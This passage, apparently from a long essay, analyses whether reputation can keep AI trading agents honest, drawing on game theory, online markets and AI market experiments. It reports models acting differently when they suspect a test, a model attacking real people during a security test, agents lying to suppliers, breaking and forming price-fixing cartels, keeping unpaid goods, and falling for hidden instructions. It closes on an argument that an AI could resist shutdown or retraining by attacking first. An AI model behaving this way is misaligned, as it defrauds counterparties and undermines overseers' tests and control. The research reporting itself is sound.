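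Suppose a shop sells an item worth 10 to the buyer at a fixed price of 9, and the clerk has no authority to change it. A brilliant negotiator might talk a flexible shopkeeper down to 2, but once it learns that arguing with the clerk is useless, it pays 9, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. The shop benefits only if it really can't give way and the buyer can't easily go elsewhere. The rule also has to concern something the shop can check. A customer who will pay any repair bill as long as the car runs is just as inflexible, but his rule lets the mechanic overcharge him.

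Press and Dyson (2012) found a way to exploit an opponent who does adapt, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*. In their version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An extortionist could follow this rule:

- after both cooperated, cooperate with probability 11/13;
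- after only the opponent defected, cooperate with probability 1/2;
- after only the extortionist defected, cooperate with probability 7/26;
- after both defected, always defect.

Press and Dyson proved that the extortionist's average gain above 1 is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who simply tries to improve his own score ends up always cooperating. He then averages 1.91 and the extortionist 3.73, although each would have averaged 3 if both had always cooperated.

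The rule needs a memory of only one round, so a person could use it against a computer as easily as a computer could use it against a person. Press and Dyson also pointed out that the rule is weak against an opponent who understands what is happening, because he can refuse to cooperate. He loses 0.91 a round by refusing, while the extortionist loses 2.73.

Later research has shown when to expect this refusal. In *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Extortion didn't last in reasonably large populations, because extortionists do badly against one another. It did well between two separate populations, where it benefited the one that adapted more slowly. Being slow to change was also an advantage in Gilboa and Samet's result.

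People often do refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), volunteers played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs did, because people held back their cooperation even when this reduced their own earnings. However, *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and colleagues, 2016) found that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones in longer games where participants knew they faced a computer. After some learning, people cooperated about as much with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones. They may see less point in punishing a machine that won't change its behaviour or feel ashamed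 of it.

Better reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee the larger share, and people can sometimes protect themselves by committing to a simple rule. But in all these games, both players can see every move and know the payoffs. A customer who can't tell that a repair is unnecessary won't know to refuse it.

### Behaviour under observation

Schneider's undercover visits were informative because the mechanics didn't know they were being studied. If they had recognised the test car, they could have treated it well and gone on cheating everyone else. This problem may be common with AI agents, since people who can't judge an agent's work will probably rely on tests by experts. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a system that can deceive and can recognise tests could look harmless in evaluations and then behave differently in use.

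In December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models before their release, reported that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model does what its developers intend.

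This doesn't show that the model believed it was in a test, that it behaved better because of the suspicion, or that it would cheat when nobody was watching. Judging whether the model can tell a test from real use also requires knowing how often it has the same suspicion in real use. A model that always suspected a test would see no chance to cheat unobserved.

A model can be aware that it is being tested without behaving differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured moved its performance in opposite directions depending on whether that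 information was right or wrong.

Other evidence points to the more worrying pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

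In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audits found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts. As cheema points out, the company gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

A small effect of this kind can make a good record almost useless as evidence of honesty. Suppose half of all agents are honest, and the rest cheat in 20% of the dealings they think nobody is checking. If dishonest agents can't recognise tests, 20 clean test results raise the probability that an agent is honest from 50% to 99%. If they recognise 95% of tests and behave well in those, the same 20 results raise it only to 55%.

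Bad behaviour in a test is more informative. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks it is in a simulation.

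Inspectors could avoid the problem by checking real sales, chosen at random after they are complete. An agent that couldn't predict which sales they would examine would have to treat every sale as one they might check. But for credence goods such as repairs, the inspectors would also have to know enough to recognise bad work.

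## Can an AI agent that is easily copied or renamed carry a reputation?

Checking an AI agent's past sales protects customers only if they can tell they are dealing with the same agent. A medieval merchant had one body and usually one name, but an AI agent can run as thousands of copies, change its behaviour overnight or come back under a new name, so customers may not know what to avoid after a bad deal.

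*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary case. A householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and gets help from other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI reports that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. A "Claude 6.1-Agent" appears in the logs, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

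### What a record describes

People could track reputation for each running copy, each version of a model, each account, or the company behind them. A running copy may last only a few seconds, so it has little future business to lose. A model version lasts longer, and its copies share whatever habits they learned in training. An account can last for years, but it identifies only whoever holds the password or cryptographic key. A company can own property and be held liable in court, but it may not know what its agents are doing.

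Each kind of change makes past conduct a weaker guide to future conduct. Copying gives many traders the same record, but Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that copies of the same model can behave differently because they may have different instructions and tools. Retraining can change a model's conduct while its product name stays the same. New instructions can change an agent's conduct without changing the model, and an outsider can sometimes insert them into text that the agent reads. If the account holder replaces the model, customers still see the ratings that the old model earned.

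Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity picks out the AI itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thin identity is enough when a company is responsible for the agent and can pay. An agent that trades on its own account needs thick identity, because the threat of lost business has to influence whatever makes its decisions.

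### One name for many copies

If customers hold every copy responsible for what one of them does, a single fraud becomes very expensive. Suppose N copies trade under one name, and exposure costs all of them their business. The honesty condition becomes

b − h ≤ δqN(h − u)/(1 − δ).

The rose wholesaler with an outside option of 0.9 stood to gain 2 by cheating and to lose at most 0.9, so even certain detection could not keep it honest. If a thousand copies with the same payoffs share a name, they lose 900 in total when a fraud by any one of them is exposed. Fraud by one copy is then profitable for the group only if fewer than one in 450 such frauds is exposed.

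This protection disappears if all the copies cheat at once, because together they gain 2,000 and lose at most 900. Copies with the same training and instructions may well react to a temptation in the same way. A copy that exists for only one task also has no reason to care about the other copies' business unless its training or instructions gave it one. The captains at Old Calabar were in a similar position, because much of the later loss fell on other people in Bristol.

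But copies can also make fraud easier to detect. In the earlier example of a garage whose careless repairs succeeded almost as often as careful ones, customers needed about 560 jobs to become suspicious. A thousand copies could finish that many in one round, so customers who pooled their results might notice the fraud before the agent had earned much from its false reputation.

### Why newcomers have to pay

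A trader caught cheating can escape the penalty by taking a new name. In the honesty condition, u then becomes what the trader can earn under that name. If customers treat newcomers like everyone else, u equals h and the trader loses nothing by being exposed.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out what it takes to restore the penalty for cheating when players can change their names. Players are paired at random each round, and everyone can see the history of every name. Two honest players get 1 each, a player who cheats an honest one gets 2 and leaves the victim with −1, and two cheats get 0 each. When names are permanent, players can keep one another honest by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can gain an extra 1 and start again under a new name.

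The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it because they will soon be established themselves. Suppose one player in ten leaves each round and a newcomer takes their place. Established players then have to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to make changing names unprofitable. Each time they cheat, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1, so the market loses 1.

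These losses are about 5% of what players would have earned if everyone had been honest. In general the share is α/(2 − α), where α is the proportion of players who leave each round, so it rises to 14% if a quarter leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better. If players instead agreed to stop cooperating once anyone cheated, a single mistake would end all cooperation.

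This burden falls even on honest newcomers. On eBay, sellers would wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. Among people trading cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation sent their card first. An AI agent with millions of past deals would be established almost everywhere it traded, so people new to a market might have to accept similar terms from it.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but it affects rich and poor differently. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. A fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and re-entering there keeps the poor out. A rich AI agent could cause the same problem in a market it shared with ordinary people.

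Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who each player is and issues one pseudonym per person for each market. Encryption can keep the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Other players distrust anyone without one, so a cheat can't start again under a new name. This works for people because an intermediary can count them. For AI agents, someone would have to decide whether a thousand copies should get one identifier or a thousand, and a sensible rule might be to issue one per owner.

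### Names for sale

A trader can also buy someone else's good name. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their past performance. When customers can't see a name change hands, there is always a market for names, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy the good ones. A clean record therefore gives customers some information but doesn't guarantee that the present owner earned it. In a later version, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

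That price can encourage honesty. A trader about to retire has no future business to protect, but he has a reason to stay honest because he may want to sell his name. Friedman and Resnick note that Tadelis found this effect in another model. But Filipovich (2000) found that in several theoretical economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

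Some AI agents already have names that their owners can sell. ERC-8004, a system for registering and rating agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers), represents each agent as a transferable token. Customers' feedback refers to the agent's number, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* Token sales are public, so customers who check can see them, unlike customers in Tadelis's model. But ERC-8004 customers would not see a change if the owner kept the token and put a different AI model behind it.

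### What online markets show

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the best experiment on the value of an online name. A dealer in old postcards, with a rating above 2,000 and only one negative comment, prepared matched pairs of lots. He listed one of each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. In 198 usable pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots under the established name, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Under the established name, 63% of the lots sold, compared with 56% under the new names.

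Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers. People who had left feedback for the dealer before the experiment made up 17% of the bidders on lots listed under his established name and 11% of the bidders on lots listed under the new names.

The premium is roughly what a dishonest seller would have lost on each sale by starting again under a new name, or $1.23 at the median price of about $15. If he had kept one buyer's money and sent nothing, the lower prices would have cancelled his gain after about 12 sales. If he had cheated 100 buyers at once, that would have taken about 1,200 sales, by which time the new name would have been well established. This estimate leaves out the lots he would have failed to sell and any action by eBay against fraud.

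Resnick and colleagues also gave some of the new names one or two negative comments. In 35 further pairs, these names sold 40% of their lots, compared with 46% for new names without negative comments, and buyers did not pay them measurably less. The sample was small, but the comments may have had little effect because the auction page showed only a seller's positive ratings minus the negative ones. Most buyers probably never clicked through to the comments, and a complaint can't deter cheating if later customers don't see it.

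Sellers can also buy praise. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private groups on Facebook and other sites where sellers bought reviews for their Amazon products. A 2021 version of the study found that buying reviews raised a product's average rating for a short time, and that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales. When sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that the fake reviews mostly helped bad products rather than giving good ones an early boost.

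In an exit scam, known as a rug pull in cryptocurrency markets, an established seller or marketplace takes its customers' money and disappears. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that has this option. A better reputation makes honesty more valuable to the agent by bringing in more business, but it also increases the amount the agent could steal, because customers entrust it with more money.

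Suppose an agent handles 100 units of customers' money each round, earns a 2% fee and has a δ of 0.99. Honest dealing is worth 200 to it. If theft ended its career, it would gain only 100 by stealing, so it would stay honest. But if it could rebuild the same business under a new name within 68 rounds, it would earn more by stealing. An agent might manage that if it could attract customers much faster than a person can.

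A fixed cost of starting again, such as a registration fee, deters large agents less than small ones, because agents with more business can steal more. Gatta and colleagues also point out that an agent that cheats can lose more by taking a new name than by keeping its old one with a lower score. Customers value a long record, which a new name lacks.

### Identity schemes for AI agents

ERC-8004 began operating in January 2026, and by mid-May people had registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. Xiong and colleagues examined the records:

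| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

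An owner can't rate its own agent directly, but it can open other accounts and rate the agent from those. One extreme score can also distort a simple average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. According to measurements cited in *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98% of feedback included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

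ERC-8004's designers warn against using unfiltered averages and expect other services to assess the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. The system also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put the registry into operation on these blockchains by May. The results therefore describe an early, unfinished system.

Standards bodies have mostly worked on a narrower problem, which is proving who is sending a request. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April 2026. These are some of the methods they cover:

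| Method | What it verifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate | which program is running, and where | what the program will do next |
| OAuth token | that a person or company granted certain permissions | who is responsible after one agent passes the task to another |
| A2A Agent Card, if signed | who published the agent's description, and that nobody altered it | whether the description is true |
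| Code computed from the model's parameters | that the model is the one in the identity document | whether its reasoning is genuine or someone has manipulated it |

No standard covers everything from registering an agent to assigning responsibility for what it does. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would tie each agent to a human or organizational owner, but its security section still read "TODO Security". In one survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If several agents share a key, the key alone can't show which of them acted.

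Researchers have proposed fuller schemes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes checking an agent's algorithm, behaviour and cryptographic key, and linking the agent to someone legally liable for it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes permanent "negative credentials" for misconduct, though these would do little against an agent that could drop its name. *AgentValve* limits how much trust honest agents extend to any group of accounts, so adding fake accounts to the group gains nothing. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

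A far more capable agent could probably get around many of these checks. It could keep a trusted key and change the model behind it, or imitate another agent's habits well enough to pass a behavioural test. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but an agent that paid itself would lose only the transaction fee. An agent could also earn genuine ratings through thousands of small, honest sales and cheat only on a large one.

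A link to a legally identified person or company is harder to fake because it depends on records the agent doesn't control. Arbel and colleagues say it is "millions of times easier" to start a new copy of an AI than to steal a human identity. An agent could still pay people to lend it their names.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold money and computing power, and an AI could act for it only with the company's digital certificate. The managing AIs would have reason to share that authority only with AIs whose goals matched their own, since others might waste the company's assets or make it liable for their crimes. Merchants in a medieval town had a similar reason to watch one another when they could lose their own goods over another member's default.

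An AI that abandoned its A-corp to take a new name would also lose the A-corp's assets, which would discourage it from switching. However, the managers might move the assets elsewhere before cheating. Arbel and colleagues expect that too few people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, so the law would have to require them. A-corps could therefore make an AI's reputation more reliable, but only where a shared enforcer already had enough power to make AIs use them.

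## How have AI agents behaved in trading experiments?

In experiments with AI traders, rules that made cheating impossible or expensive have worked better than public ratings, but ratings had little chance to work in the two main experiments. Most of the traders were language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers gave each one a role, a goal and a list of permitted moves, and usually let it trade only with other models.

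### A market with cheats in it

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a barter market of 18 agents, all running the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make only one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. The agents were told that they had no obligation to cooperate and that their only goal was their own gain.

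The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four cheats after round 50, four after round 100 and eight after round 150, so that cheats ended up as 16 of the 34 traders. The cheats were simple programs that never kept a bargain. In one version of the market, agents could only exchange messages. Seven other versions each added something to that, and the table shows what an average honest agent gained:

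| Addition to the market | Rounds 1–50 (no cheats) | Rounds 151–200 (16 cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and seek partners, with public scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Nothing (messages only) | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
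| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator was a neutral part of the simulation that carried out any trade both sides handed to it, so neither could cheat. Agents used it for 57.8% of their trades. It charged nothing, made no mistakes and took no bribes, unlike the judge in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model, who could be tempted to sell false reports. Its success is therefore evidence of how much an ideal shared enforcer helps, but provides little evidence about reputation.

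The other formal remedies were expensive and slow. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only exchange messages. They also broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due. Few agents would pay to file a complaint or punish a cheat when everyone else would share the benefit.

The market with reputation scores did worse than the one with messages alone, but this is weak evidence against scores. Ng and Shen ran each version once, and the market with scores was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. Every agent, apparently including the new cheats, began with a perfect score of 1, whereas some markets make newcomers earn trust. The scores also changed slowly, so an agent that cheated in its first five trades still had 0.59. The cheats would have cheated whatever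 the consequences, so scores could help honest agents avoid them but couldn't deter them.

The market with only messages did better than its place in the table suggests. Its agents remembered how each partner had treated them and could warn everyone else, so they could already use bilateral and multilateral punishment. Honest agents' gains fell by only 11% between the first 50 rounds and the last 50, even though almost half the traders were cheats by then.

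Ng and Shen next attacked the market that had the mediator. They replaced the simple cheats with DeepSeek-V3 agents instructed to do as much damage as possible, and rewrote those instructions five times. The first attempt raised honest agents' gains by 14%, but the last cut them by 13.3%. In that last attempt, the attackers cited a real trade and added an accusation that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

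Each attack also ran only once, so chance may account for part of these effects. But any system that relies on news about traders is vulnerable to this method. In the eleventh century, Samhun ben Da'ud complained that letters blaming him for another man's default had spread around the Mediterranean. The attackers here were no cleverer than their victims, and a far stronger agent could probably invent more convincing rumours.

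### Sellers who know more than buyers

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which only sellers knew a product's quality before the sale. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as a high-quality one made $6, compared with $4 for selling a real one, and the buyer lost $4. After each sale, the buyer could give the seller a thumbs up or down.

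In some runs, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If it was false, the seller forfeited the deposit, $8 for a claim of high quality, and the buyer received it. These are the averages over five runs of each market:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
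| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The deposit works like the court penalty F in the honesty condition. A deceptive seller earns, on average, $6 minus $8 times the chance of a challenge, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly once that chance exceeds one in four. This doesn't depend on future sales, so the deposit still deters cheating in the last round.

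Ratings could not have deterred a seller that cared only about profit. Buyers had more money than they could spend and bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. Such a seller would have cheated on every sale, but only about 13% of sales were deceptive when ratings were used alone. GPT-4o was therefore much more honest than its incentives required. The experiment can't show how well ratings work when buyers act on them.

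The sellers planned more dishonesty than they carried out. Lei and colleagues questioned them before they acted. In the ratings-only market, every seller knew when the game would end and planned to exploit it. About 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, and 43% to take advantage of the early rounds, before ratings appeared. Their reasoning also turned more towards deception in the later rounds. The towns Greif described solved this last-round problem by making younger merchants pay for an older one's default.

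In further runs, Lei and colleagues put sellers under financial pressure through messages that the sellers could exchange. Deposits almost eliminated deception when the pressure came from higher platform fees or debt. In a price war, deposits made little difference, with 8 deceptive sales compared with 10 under ratings alone. Deceptive sales under ratings alone fell from 46 to between 7 and 10 in each of these runs, although pressure might have been expected to increase them. The reason is unclear, but the messages themselves may have changed how the sellers behaved.

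AI sellers may deceive human buyers too. Lei and colleagues designed their market partly to repeat an experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which AI agents sold to people. Those agents misrepresented quality when only ratings restrained them, and deposits reduced the deception.

### When the stronger model bargains

An agent can also take advantage of a weaker one without breaking a promise. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronic devices and properties. The seller knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had a budget. To measure the effect of ability, they paired a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with itself and with weaker models, and compared the 39 deals that every pairing completed.

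When two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Weaker buyers facing the same seller paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than the strong buyer. Weaker sellers lost more, receiving 6.9% to 14.1% less for the same goods. The models were weak by today's standards and made some crude errors. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

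For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025, with $100 each to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

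For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of users who gave that instruction.

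The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. After seeing the results of all four markets, they rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

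Reputation would have been little help to these people even if they had noticed. Opus had delivered what it promised, so there was no offence to report. A loss of $2.45 is also hard to see in a single sale of second-hand goods, because nobody knows their proper price. People can see it only by comparing many similar deals, as Anthropic did.

A more capable model doesn't always take more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining in supply chains. In one set of tests, the small, older GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal as a buyer, while GPT-5.2, which agreed to terms that left more for the seller, earned $2,059. How much an agent takes therefore depends on its goals as well as its skill.

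Buying agents have other weaknesses that a seller could exploit. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. A seller facing such buyers gains more from replying quickly than from having the best record or the lowest price. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' gains, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

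Some of the simulated businesses advertised fake awards or reviews, or hid instructions to the buying agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks, but GPT-4o and two smaller models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. A false reputation can therefore deceive one customer's agent but not another's. However, the agents in this market did not learn from earlier dealings, so businesses that tricked them did not lose later trade as a result.

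### A year of selling drinks

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, studies longer dealings in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, trying to finish with as much money as possible. It has to find suppliers and order stock by email. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

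A price-fixing agreement in the Arena is a good test of repeated dealing, because no court would enforce it. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street, according to Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. They could email one another under human names, and they could send complaints to management. Management always replied that it might or might not act, and it never did.

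Each model paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, and matched the new price. Sol then demanded that management punish Opus.

The honesty condition helps to explain why Sol risked little by breaking the agreement. Suppose the three machines split the customers equally when their prices match. If Sol kept the agreement, it would make 65 cents on every third bottle, or about 22 cents per bottle sold on the street. If it undercut the others, it could make 64 cents on every bottle until they responded. A price war that wiped out everyone's profit would then cost Sol 22 cents on each later bottle sold on the street, enough to deter a patient seller. But if both rivals only matched its price,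 Sol would still make about 21 cents per bottle, so undercutting them would bring a large gain at once and cost almost nothing afterwards.

Opus 5 was the least reliable of the three. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus abandoned an agreement with Kimi and hid this for a week, while it and Sol undercut Kimi. It also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers elsewhere, and it ignored customers who were owed refunds. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, promised customers refunds that it didn't pay.

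Behaviour varied considerably between versions of Claude. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of water to $3, according to Futurism. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices at times, but they found no cases of the earlier deception. Opus 4.8 also earned less.

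The deception returned within two weeks in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about a rival quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. It planned to make a competitor buy his stock from Fable, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A supplier who had learned to trust Opus 4.8 would have been unwise to trust the next Claude model.

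By September, the newest models had stopped colluding but were still cheating suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of saying nothing when a supplier sent the same order twice.

GPT-6 Sol finished the year with an average of $14,428, compared with $10,537 for Grok and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. All three deceived suppliers, so these figures can't show whether deception made them more money. But GPT-6 Sol had the second-highest average of any model, despite any business it lost by keeping goods it hadn't paid for.

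The models' instructions to make as much money as they could may have encouraged this conduct. But according to TechFeed, Anthropic reported in July, five days before Andon Labs published its Arena results, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be accurate, because an agent may be honest in a standard audit and ruthless when it has competitors to beat.

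### From test markets to real ones

None of these experiments gave people a rating system to use when trading with a far more capable AI. Ng and Shen studied reputation among copies of a single model, as did Lei and colleagues. Anthropic and Zhu and colleagues each matched stronger models with weaker ones, but their agents had little at stake in later deals. The Arena had both unequal models and repeated dealings, but its traders were all AI systems competing for the same customers.

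Some agents also recognise that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. An agent that recognises a test has little reason to protect its reputation with trading partners who may not exist, so its conduct may reveal little about how it would treat real ones.

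Even when the goods were real, the sums at stake have been small, so the agents have had almost nothing to steal. The average price in Anthropic's market was about $20. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. One business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two and lost $503.

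The researchers could also stop any of these simulations, and no agent could take goods by force. GPT-6 Sol came closest when it kept stock it hadn't paid for, but that was fraud rather than force, because the supplier had chosen to send the goods. The agents also had little control over their outside option, u, because each market's rules largely fixed it. In Ng and Shen's market, an agent that nobody would trade with earned nothing, since it had no use for the good it made. This put u at zero, which is the best case for reputation. In Lei and colleagues' market, a seller with terrible ratings still sold everything, which is the worst case. A far stronger agent in a real market might be able to raise u by finding other customers, or by producing or taking what it needs.

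## Would a stronger AI gain more from continued trade than from taking everything once?

An AI agent that could take goods by force would have to choose between trading and plundering, as an armed caravan does when it reaches a village. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that such an AI could do better by trading, because it can seize people's wealth only once but can trade with them indefinitely. Their argument applies only to an AI that would risk heavy losses in a fight, and only if the law gives AIs rights they don't have today.

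### Why each side might attack first

Salib and Goldstein start with an AI that can plan ahead, act in the world and pursue goals that differ somewhat from its owner's. Under present law it is the owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't pursue its goals once the company has shut it down or retrained it, so it has reason to resist, and the police and the government would side with the company. Each side could therefore gain by disabling the other for good. These are the payoffs in their model:

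| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
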